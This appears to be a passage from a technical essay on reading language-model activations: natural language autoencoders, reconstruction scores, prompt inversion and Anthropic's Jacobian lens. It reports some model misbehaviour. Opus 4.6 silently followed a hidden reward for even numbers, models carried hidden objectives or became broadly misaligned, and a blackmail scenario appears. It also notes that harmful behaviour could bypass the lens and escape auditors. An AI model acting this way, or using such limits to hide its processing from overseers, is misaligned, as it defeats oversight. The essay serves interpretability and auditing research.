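Under the inequality, a description can still state things that the activation doesn't encode explicitly. In the Joseon chronicle example, if the activation at "Jos" encodes a purge of the Sarim faction and narrows down which one, a verbalizer that knows Korean history can work out the year 1519. This adds no information about the text, because anyone with the same knowledge could infer the year from the activation. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the verbalizer infers the right year.

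Denamganaï also points out that the chain changes if the reader doesn't know the weights. Activations then carry information about the weights as well as the text. In the Taboo experiments, for example, fine-tuning had put the secret word in the weights. For an ideal reader who knows the weights, the activations at all positions add no information to the text, because the reader could compute them by running the model.

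Real readers, unlike ideal ones, can't use all the information they have. A person with the prompt and all of Qwen's weights has, in the technical sense, complete information about every activation, but still can't tell what the model is doing. The main reason to want a description is that, as Denamganaï notes, it could make a fact easier to use than the activation does, even though it can't contain more information about that fact.

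A description can identify an activation exactly without explaining anything. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represents Texas when given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppose a verbalizer quoted this prompt word for word, in about ten tokens, and the reconstructor ran the target model on it. The rebuilt activation would be perfect, but a reader would learn nothing about Texas. The reader would learn something important from a description such as "the model has worked out that the state is Texas", but the activation rebuilt from it would be poor because a huge number of prompts fit that description.

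Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the first outcome "input inversion" and expected it might happen. They suggest that with a limit of 500 tokens, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting the input, but they think more training pressure could bring the problem back. A prompt of a few dozen tokens would easily fit within the limit.

### Recovering the prompt

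In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, so the activation holds all the information in the prompt. Their assumptions cover standard models with random starting weights and ordinary training.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero of being chosen at random. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so with probability one, randomly chosen weights give all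 of them different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that training steps don't move the weights onto a set where two prompts share the same activation.

They also searched for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts that gave the same activation in any of the models they tested. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and still found no match.

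Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt one token at a time. Once it has the first t − 1 tokens, it runs the model on candidates for the next one and keeps the candidate whose activation matches the one observed at position t. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

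SIPIT needs the activation at every position, but a verbalizer usually gets only one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of GPT-2, also uses a vector for every token. Nikolaou and colleagues say the input can in principle be recovered from the last activation alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

They conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the reason can't be that the information is missing. This is too strong for practical purposes, because the theorem guarantees that two activations differ, but not by how much. The number 0.700003 encodes both a 7 and a 3, but reading the 3 takes six-digit precision, which 16-bit numbers don't have. Von Strauss found that in the hardest cases, activations move less per changed token as prompts get longer. This fits the limited bandwidth that Cho and colleagues describe. Traces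 of an early word may persist in theory but be too faint for the later layers to use.

With 16-bit numbers, the guarantee can't hold for every prompt. A vector of 57,344 bits has 2⁵⁷³⁴⁴ possible values, and there are more possible prompts than that once prompts are longer than about 3,330 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore share an activation, although nearly all the prompts in this count are gibberish.

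*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, under which a model is invertible if someone can actually find a function that inverts it. By that standard, single activations are only partly invertible so far. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one last-token activation into input vectors for a second language model, which then guessed the original text. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, the method recovered about half the tokens. A judge model rated how well the guesses preserved the topic at 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1, depending on the models involved.

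For Llama-3.1-8B, the score for matching words fell from about 0.60 on 8-token passages to 0.36 on 64-token passages, while the topic was better preserved. In one example, a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards was decoded as a list of 14 films submitted to the 80th. A better decoder might recover more, so these scores are a lower limit on what the activations hold.

### Packing a text into one vector

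In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a vector can hold when it is optimized for storage. They kept Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed, placed one extra vector in front of a text, and adjusted that vector until the model could predict the text from it. With one such vector, the model correctly predicted at least 99% of the tokens in book passages of 1,568 tokens.

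For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. But the vector removed a similar amount of uncertainty in both cases, about 4,870 bits for the books and 4,540 for the random words. Its capacity is therefore better measured in bits than in tokens. The vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, so the model could use about 7% of the raw capacity.

Kuratov and colleagues applied the 99% standard while giving the model the correct preceding tokens at each step. Tarasov and colleagues found that when the model had to continue from its own output, it often went wrong in the first two tokens and never recovered. They therefore added the text one token at a time, and moved on only when the model could reproduce everything so far. They still fitted an average of 1,438 tokens into one vector.

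However, these vectors don't work like a summary. Putting one in front of the original text lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and the model lost almost all of its ability to write out answers. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vectors work through "brittle steering", which forces a certain output without encoding meaning that the model can use for anything else. How much a vector can store also depends on the model that decodes it. Vectors could store less when the researchers cut models down to their first few layers.

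One decoder can extract 4,400 bits from a vector built specially for it. The activations that a verbalizer describes come from reading ordinary text, and nobody has recovered close to that much from one of them. A 16-token passage contains at most about 270 bits, and Zhao and colleagues could recover only part of that. Still, a 150-token description holds roughly 450 bits, which is too few to capture everything that a vector of this size can carry in usable form.

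### What a short code leaves out

When a description can't hold everything in a vector, rate-distortion theory, another part of Shannon's work, gives the smallest number of bits that can keep the average error below a chosen level. Here the error is squared error, which NLA training minimises.

Suppose an activation consists of three independent numbers, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with variances of 6, 3 and 1. Without any information about a particular activation, the best guess for each number is its average, which gives a total expected squared error of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. How many bits does it take to reduce the error to 3?

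The optimal code sets a common level θ. Any direction with a variance above θ gets just enough bits to reduce its error to θ. Any direction with a variance at or below θ gets no bits, and its whole variance remains as error. In symbols, with σᵢ² for the variance of direction i and Dᵢ for its remaining error:

Dᵢ = min(θ, σᵢ²)

bits = Σ ½ log₂(σᵢ² / Dᵢ)

The three errors add up to 3 when θ = 1. The first direction then gets ½ log₂ 6 ≈ 1.3 bits, the second gets ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.8, and the third gets ½ log₂ 1 = 0, so the code drops the third direction and uses about 2.1 bits in total. (Fractions of a bit are averages over many activations encoded together.) The code removes 7 of the 10 units of error, so it explains 70% of the variance.

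| Allowed error | Variance explained | Bits for variance 6 | Bits for variance 3 | Bits for variance 1 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

As the number of bits shrinks, the optimal code drops the direction with the lowest variance first, regardless of how much that direction affects the model's behaviour. The third direction could decide whether the model refuses a request, and a code that explains 70% of the variance would still leave it out. If each unit of error in that direction counted ten times as much, the optimal code would treat its variance as 10 and give it more bits than either of the others. But choosing that weight would require knowing in advance that the direction mattered.

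In the experiment on confidence in Gemma 3 27B, changing activations by a few percent of their length substantially changed how often the model abstained. Because reconstruction error is squared, missing a change equal to 5% of an activation's length adds an error of only 0.25% of its squared length. A reconstruction could therefore get the model's confidence badly wrong and lose very little of its score. Content that a model can report in words also tends to account for a small share of the variance in its activations.

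Real activations are sometimes easier to describe than the three-number example, because many features are zero most of the time and large when they are active. Suppose a direction has the value 10 in 1% of activations and 0 in the rest. Its variance is about 1, the same as that of the direction the code dropped. But a code can report it perfectly using an average of 0.08 bits, the entropy of the 99% coin, by mentioning it only when it is present. Text is well suited to this, since a writer doesn't have to list what is absent. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian takes the most bits to describe, so the example overstates how many bits such features need.

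The directions in a real activation are correlated. A bread recipe, for example, is likely to have an instructional tone, units of measurement and words for kitchen equipment. The word "recipe" lets a reconstructor fill in much of the rest, so a few words can explain more of the variance than their bit count suggests. When a recipe is unusual, the reconstructor will fill in the wrong details.

Text is much less flexible than the optimal code, which can assign any string of bits to any activation. A verbalizer has to write one description at a time in something close to English, using words that already have meanings. It can write "fairly confident" in two words, but it has no short phrase for a position on the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. A description may therefore include a direction with a small variance instead of one with a large variance because the first is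 easier to put into words.

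## Measuring a description by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder comes with a way to estimate how much its descriptions leave out. The reconstructor learns about an activation only from the description, so a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original means that the description conveyed a lot. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

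Here h is an activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ is the average of all the activations. The first average is the reconstruction error. The second is the error from ignoring the descriptions and guessing h̄ every time.

Suppose activations had only two numbers each, and we tested an NLA on two of them. Their average is (0.8, 0.4).

| Activation | Rebuilt version | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
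|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.2 = 0.6. The cosine similarity is much higher, at 0.96 for each rebuilt version, but guessing the average would already give a cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with an FVE of 0.

In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100s. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report an FVE of 0.75–0.80 for the public NLAs for open models, and about 0.75 when they repeated the training on three open models.

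The researchers scale every activation to length 1 before computing the error, so FVE measures only how closely the rebuilt vector's direction matches the original's. For two vectors of length 1, the squared error is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. It is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for vectors at right angles and 4 for opposite vectors.

Scaling keeps the proportions within an activation. If the signal for Texas is twice as strong as the signal for "capital", it stays twice as strong. But scaling removes information about the vector's overall length, which affects how far later layers can change its direction by adding their outputs to it. In Gemma-3-27B, a few activations are far longer than the rest. The verbalizer gets no direct information about which ones these are, and omitting this from a description doesn't lower the score.

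### Why 70% of the variance is not 70% of the meaning

An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if we always guessed the average activation. It doesn't mean that the description contains 70% of the facts in the activation. As the rate-distortion example showed, a description can omit something that decides the model's behaviour and still score almost as high.

Text can also score well without being an interpretation of the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of the finished Claude NLAs, although scores for different models aren't strictly comparable. A reader would learn a little about the text from those 12 tokens, but nothing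 about what the model had done with it.

FVE can also miss information that a description does convey. The reconstructor has to commit to one vector for each description z. Its best choice points in the direction of μ(z), the average of all the activations that would lead to that description. Lek and colleagues show that the expected squared error is then:

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

In their example, four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, which provides one bit of information. But right and left average to zero, just as all four do, so the expected error is 2 with or without the description.

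Lek and colleagues propose an alternative called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify "right" as correct. Under the new reward, the description earns about one bit. On three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as those of ordinary NLAs, and they contained fewer unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to this. It is also unclear how often real descriptions are like "horizontal".

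### What carries the score

A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could develop a private code in which the choice of words carries information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. So the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

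Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, and so did removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both losses because both rewrites delete information. The second loss is still a little worrying, because the contradictory claims helped the reconstructor even though they can't all be true. One possible reason is that when an activation fits two endings, a description that confidently gives both produces a better rebuilt vector than a description that picks one.

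*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar tests on the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is based on cosine similarity, with 0 for mismatched activations and 1 for a perfect match.

| Change to the description | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
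| Substitute synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the gist of the description. Shuffling the words removes most of the score, so topic words alone are apparently not enough to produce it. The score may instead drop because the reconstructor never trained on scrambled text and so performs poorly on it.

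The same doubt applies to another of Dingeto's results. When the reconstructor received the original text instead of a description, it scored only 0.27, which suggests that descriptions convey much more about an activation than the text does. Dingeto attributes only a small part of this gap to the reconstructor's familiarity with descriptions. But Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor, which was trained on raw text, did well with only 12 tokens of it, so I expect familiarity explains more of the gap than Dingeto suggests.

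The part of a description about the final token seems to matter most for rebuilding the activation. The LessWrong post *some observations about nla explanations* examined descriptions of 40,000 activations from Gemma-3-12B, half from ordinary text and half from chats. Nearly all the descriptions had three parts: the kind of document, the surrounding passage and the final token. Deleting the part about the final token increased the reconstruction error much more than deleting the other two, which barely affected it.

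The post also reports that activations were easy to rebuild for whole words and hard to rebuild for spaces and punctuation. Its author suggests that a model processing "rhythmic" is probably representing something about rhythm, whereas a space can occur in any context. A good average score may therefore depend heavily on tokens whose identity is enough to predict most of the activation, and anyone with the transcript already knows that identity.

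The pattern may not hold everywhere. *nla thought anchors*, a LessWrong post about the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, found that the first sentence of a description mattered most for reconstruction on grade-school maths problems. The two posts used different models, texts and ways of dividing up the descriptions, so their results don't strictly conflict. The maths post also found that reconstruction was about 30% worse when the model had got the problem wrong, which are the cases an auditor would most want to understand.

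### Editing a description to change the model's output

A reconstruction score can't show whether the model uses the content of a description. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and measured the effect on the model. For the couplet about the carrot, they took the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors. The researchers then added the difference between them to the real activation:

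Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the edited words correspond to a direction the model uses. It doesn't test the part of the activation that the reconstructor failed to rebuild, because the formula keeps the original h, which still contains that part. The subtraction also cancels any error that the two rebuilt vectors share. The push was very large compared with the few percent of an activation's length that changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained.

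A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the activation's original length. This discards everything the description left out. On Opus 4.6, the replacement did not change the model's behaviour.

The part of the activation that the reconstructor missed can't explain why the model kept its "rabbit" rhyme, because the replacement removed that part too. Information about "rabbit" must have reached the later layers by another route, such as other tokens or earlier layers at the line break, and the rebuilt vector didn't override it. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA worked on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. So a description can carry enough of a plan to change the rhyme without the rest of the activation, at least at the right layer.

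In the steering experiment, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so Δ may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the token that ends that code. They then averaged Δ over the five and added it at that token only.

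The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a push in a random direction, and all of its answers were still numbers. The edit reversed only whether even numbers were good or bad, so the description had probably captured something the model uses when choosing its answer. Like the steering on the poem, this steering leaves the unrebuilt part of the activation in place. The setup is fragile. Small changes to the prompt affect whether the model answers with an even number at all, and the behaviour did not replicate on Anthropic's public API.

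### Whether a higher score means a more useful description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. Performance improved as FVE rose during training, though some of the gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but did best on four of the five tasks, possibly because Opus 4.6 is a more capable model. FVE is therefore a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

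Lek and colleagues tested whether training adds specific information to the descriptions or only topics. They used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and had another model answer questions from the descriptions alone. After the warm start, this model typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability when it read the right description as when it read the other text's. Within a few hundred training updates, the ratio rose to between 3 and 11. The descriptions became more specific, but unsupported claims also became more common. As Denamganaï argues, the reward favours whatever distinguishes one activation from another, whether or not it is true.

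Bazzani and Mossing designed tests that are closer to an auditor's work. Three of them concern things that Qwen3-8B picks up from a text but can't reliably report: a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This is one of the better arguments for using descriptions, though the advantage may shrink with stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

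In another test, Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct answer, then one with the square marking a wrong answer. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, a judge model had to decide from a description whether the square had misled it or it would have made the same mistake anyway. A test on competition maths checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible solution method when the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

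Every test score improved dramatically in the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the results diverged:

- The descriptions kept getting better for most of training at revealing secret words in the Taboo models and concepts that the researchers had injected.
- Scores for the blogger's age and the misleading mark stayed roughly flat.
- Scores for the maths methods and the book's period fell, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising.

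Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the flat scores may reflect a lack of information in the activations, which training could not fix. They suggest that the other scores fell because the verbalizer replaced useful content with content that helped reconstruction more. This would be expected when a description has limited space and the reward depends only on squared error.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Both groups found that training can make descriptions more informative, and Anthropic's version of the test with marked answers measures only whether the marks are correct, which is a fact about the text. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that more training isn't always better. In one model with a hidden objective, descriptions mentioned the objective more often as training went on, but with an unexplained spike about halfway through. When the researchers fine-tuned verbalizers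 to answer questions, those that had only had the warm start sometimes did better than those trained further. So anyone choosing when to stop training an NLA should test it on the task they care about rather than rely on FVE.

### Several layers and positions

A description leaves out some information because the activation given to the verbalizer never contained it. For six of the Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA revealed the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. They therefore built a version whose verbalizer receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one token. Its reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. The new version revealed those secret words and injected concepts better than the standard NLA, and did about as well or better on the other tests.

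They also gave the verbalizer a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens, using weights it learned during training. This improved its guesses about when a book was written and made little difference elsewhere. With these changes and a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims, the verbalizer beat the standard NLA on most of the tests.

A wider input makes the score harder to interpret. The description can include information from 28 layers but is rewarded only for what helps rebuild one of them. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The FVE was about 0.8, but the 12 tokens alone were enough to reach 0.64. The test results were not noticeably worse, so the copying had not yet displaced the useful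 content.

Describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the compute needed, but it dilutes anything present at only one token. Descriptions of wider averages revealed the secret word less often, since it shows up mainly at the start of the model's turn. When the model had made up a record or a status, descriptions of wider averages revealed this more often, until the stretch became longer than the made-up passage.

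### Describing the difference between two activations

A verbalizer can describe the difference between two activations instead of a single activation. This is useful for finding what fine-tuning has changed in a model, because subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's removes what they share. Content that accounts for little of the variance in either activation can make up most of the difference.

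NLAs train only on whole activations, so it isn't obvious that they can describe a difference. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first tried word analogies on the public NLAs for four open models. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", the calculation is:

h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

Across about 30,000 such combinations, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the target word (here "queen") when the activations came from the words themselves. The subtracted word almost never appeared. Even when the activation for the third word ("woman") never produced the target on its own, the combination did so 77% to 82% of the time. The verbalizers' descriptions therefore reflected the arithmetic and not just related words.

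An NLA for the original model often works on fine-tuned versions too. The FVE mostly stayed about the same or rose for lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models. It fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for versions of Llama-3.3-70B on prompts related to their fine-tuning. The NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on trillions of additional tokens. The increases don't necessarily mean better descriptions, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues divided every error by the variance of the original model's activations. A fine-tuned model whose activations vary less could score higher for that reason alone.

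They then subtracted the original models' activations from those of the Taboo models and described the differences. For most of the secret words, some descriptions contained the word. The best positions were usually before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need a special prompt or any output from the model. However, descriptions for every Taboo model often included "book", so finding that word is only weak evidence.

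Further training on differences, with a bonus for including the right word, raised the share of descriptions that contained the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B models that were not in the training set. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The method did less well on three models that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning, for example on bad medical advice. An AI agent used the descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and its reports averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.18 with activation oracles and 3.55 with a method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. An agent that could only chat with the models averaged 1.80. The NLA descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent mistook the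 recurring genre labels for the main finding.

Rescaling also gives every difference the same fixed length before the verbalizer receives it, so a description can't show whether fine-tuning changed the activation a lot or hardly at all.

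## Which parts of an activation have words

Longer training can't help a verbalizer describe content that English has no word for. One way to find out how much of an activation has words is to measure how much of it a given vocabulary covers. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic did this with a language model's own vocabulary, its list of tokens.

### One direction per token

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and others, introduced the Jacobian lens. For each token, the lens finds a direction in the activation that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

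Suppose we change the activation h at position t very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the residual stream at the end of the model, both at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. For a small enough change, doubling the change doubles its effect, so a single matrix describes the whole relationship. This matrix is called the Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

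J = average of ∂h_end(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

They did this separately for each layer. The lens then works like the logit lens with one extra matrix:

scores = W · norm(J h)

Each row of the matrix WJ belongs to one token, and that row is the token's direction.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, strengthening the "spider" direction makes the answer "8" more likely. Most texts contain no question about legs, so this effect should mostly disappear from the average, while the tendency to say "spider" remains.

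On another two-step prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers, because it is trained to predict the final output. In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers lack content the model could verbalize or the lens fails to read it.

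### The J-space

A model has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so sums of token directions can produce practically any activation if we allow enough of them. To get a meaningful answer about what tokens can express, the researchers allowed only a few directions at a time, with no negative weights:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with every c ≥ 0

Each v is a token's direction and each c is its strength. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce. The vector in the J-space closest to an activation is the activation's J-space part, and the remainder is the activation minus that part.

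The researchers usually set k to 25 or less. They chose this limit by adding token directions until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took a median of about 25 directions. The J-space part then explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

### Which part changes the model's report

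To test what the J-space part does, the researchers needed a representation of a concept that didn't come from the lens. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation just before the response and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a sum of 16 token directions (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6–7% of the variance.

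Next, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. In one example the model chose soccer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". They repeated this across fourteen categories and compared the swap with swaps of the same size along each part of the concept vectors.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five outputs |
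|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space parts of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders of the two concept vectors | 5% |

The remainder's small effect also seems to pass through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant token directions at their original strengths in every layer, the 5% fell to zero.

Making all the changes the same size favours the J-space part. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so the experiment scaled it up much more than the remainder. The result shows that the J-space part's direction is much more effective at changing reports, but not how much each part contributes at its original size.

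This result is also partly a product of the method. The researchers chose directions that make the model say particular words, so changing those directions should change what it says. A test of silent reasoning on 90 two-step questions is more informative. The researchers built a vector for each unstated middle step, such as the country China, again without using the lens. The J-space part of the vector typically held 10–15% of its variance. Replacing that part with the J-space part for another country or concept changed the final answer accordingly in 61% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the token directions were held in place.

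### Content the model uses without naming it

A model can also use content whose name is absent from the J-space. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, the model answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", although neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions and the model answered correctly. Only the question changed, so it must have brought the name into the J-space.

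The researchers found the same pattern for past tense and several other properties. For example, the model wrote "colour" to continue a passage in British spelling even when the lens showed little or no sign of a word for the dialect.

In another experiment, a probe for a property and the lens's ranking of the property's name gave different results. A real past-tense sentence raised the score of a tense probe by six standard deviations, even though the researchers had removed the J-space part from the probe, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the ranking, but the score of a similar probe for Python code hardly changed. So a readout of "python" doesn't establish that the model has classified the code as Python.

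The researchers then tested which tasks depend on the named content. They gave the model Spanish passages and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". In passages with fixed-width lines, they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Was the name or number in the lens's readouts? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | Still wrote Spanish |
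| Name the passage's language | Yes | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue a passage with the right line width | No | Broke the line in the same place |
| State the number of characters in a line | Yes | 65 instead of 46 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, at the most positions | S instead of F |

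These results are for one passage of each kind, but the pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line width. In the first row, "Spanish" was in the J-space, but the model evidently didn't need it there to write Spanish. A description that correctly reports "Spanish" would therefore name content that the model doesn't use for this task, at least in that form.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest token directions at every position, apart from those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, as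 ordinary text continuation does. An auditor reading the lens's list of words would then see no sign of it.

### Is the other 90% unsayable?

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the J-space makes up "less than a tenth of the overall activity" inside Claude. This doesn't imply that over 90% of an activation can't be put into words.

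A property can be outside the J-space and still be easy to describe in words. In the adjective experiment, the property "the next word is an adjective" was outside the J-space on one question and inside it on another. Being outside the J-space means that the model is not currently disposed to say the word, but a separate verbalizer may still be able to produce it.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations entirely in words, and reconstructions from those descriptions explain 60% to 80% of the variance, far more than the J-space's 10%. The comparison is rough because the models and calculations differ, and because a reconstructor can fill in much that a description never states. The share of an activation that words can express could therefore be well below 60%, but the J-space's 10% is not an upper limit on it.

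Like FVE, a share of the variance is not a share of the facts. Gurnee and the other researchers found that sparse autoencoder features aligned with the J-space were active more strongly than average but, in the later part of the middle layers, less often.

The size of an activation's J-space part also depends on how many token directions we allow. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and two of the token directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we allow only one direction, the best approximation is (3, 0), which keeps 9 of the 10 units of squared length. If we allow two, we can reproduce the activation exactly. Real activations don't divide so neatly, but the J-space part never shrinks when the limit is raised. The researchers call their choice of the limit, k, "somewhat arbitrary".

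Finally, the Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit into one token. In a scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive, the lens gave "black", a fragment of "blackmail". The researchers therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. To make each word's template, they had Claude write short passages leading up to the word and averaged the activations at the ends of those passages. They then corrected the averages for the way activations usually vary, much as Sadeghi and Becker did for their probes. As hidden words grew from one token to four, the Jacobian lens became much worse at finding them, while the template lens stayed about as good. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German.

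An oracle lens extends this to phrases that nobody has listed in advance. One model proposes phrases, a second model with fixed weights turns each phrase into a direction, and a sum of these directions approximates the activation. In the blackmail scenario, the phrases included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him", which express content that single tokens can't. On Haiku 4.5, the method explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10%, because whitening rescales activations so that every direction varies equally, which gives faint directions as much weight as strong ones.

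Even the J-space isn't fully described by a list of words, because it can contain the right words without their combined meaning. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify how the three are related. If the model represents who lent a book to whom, a readout of "Alice", "Bob" and "lent" doesn't show which of them was the lender.

### What outside reviewers questioned

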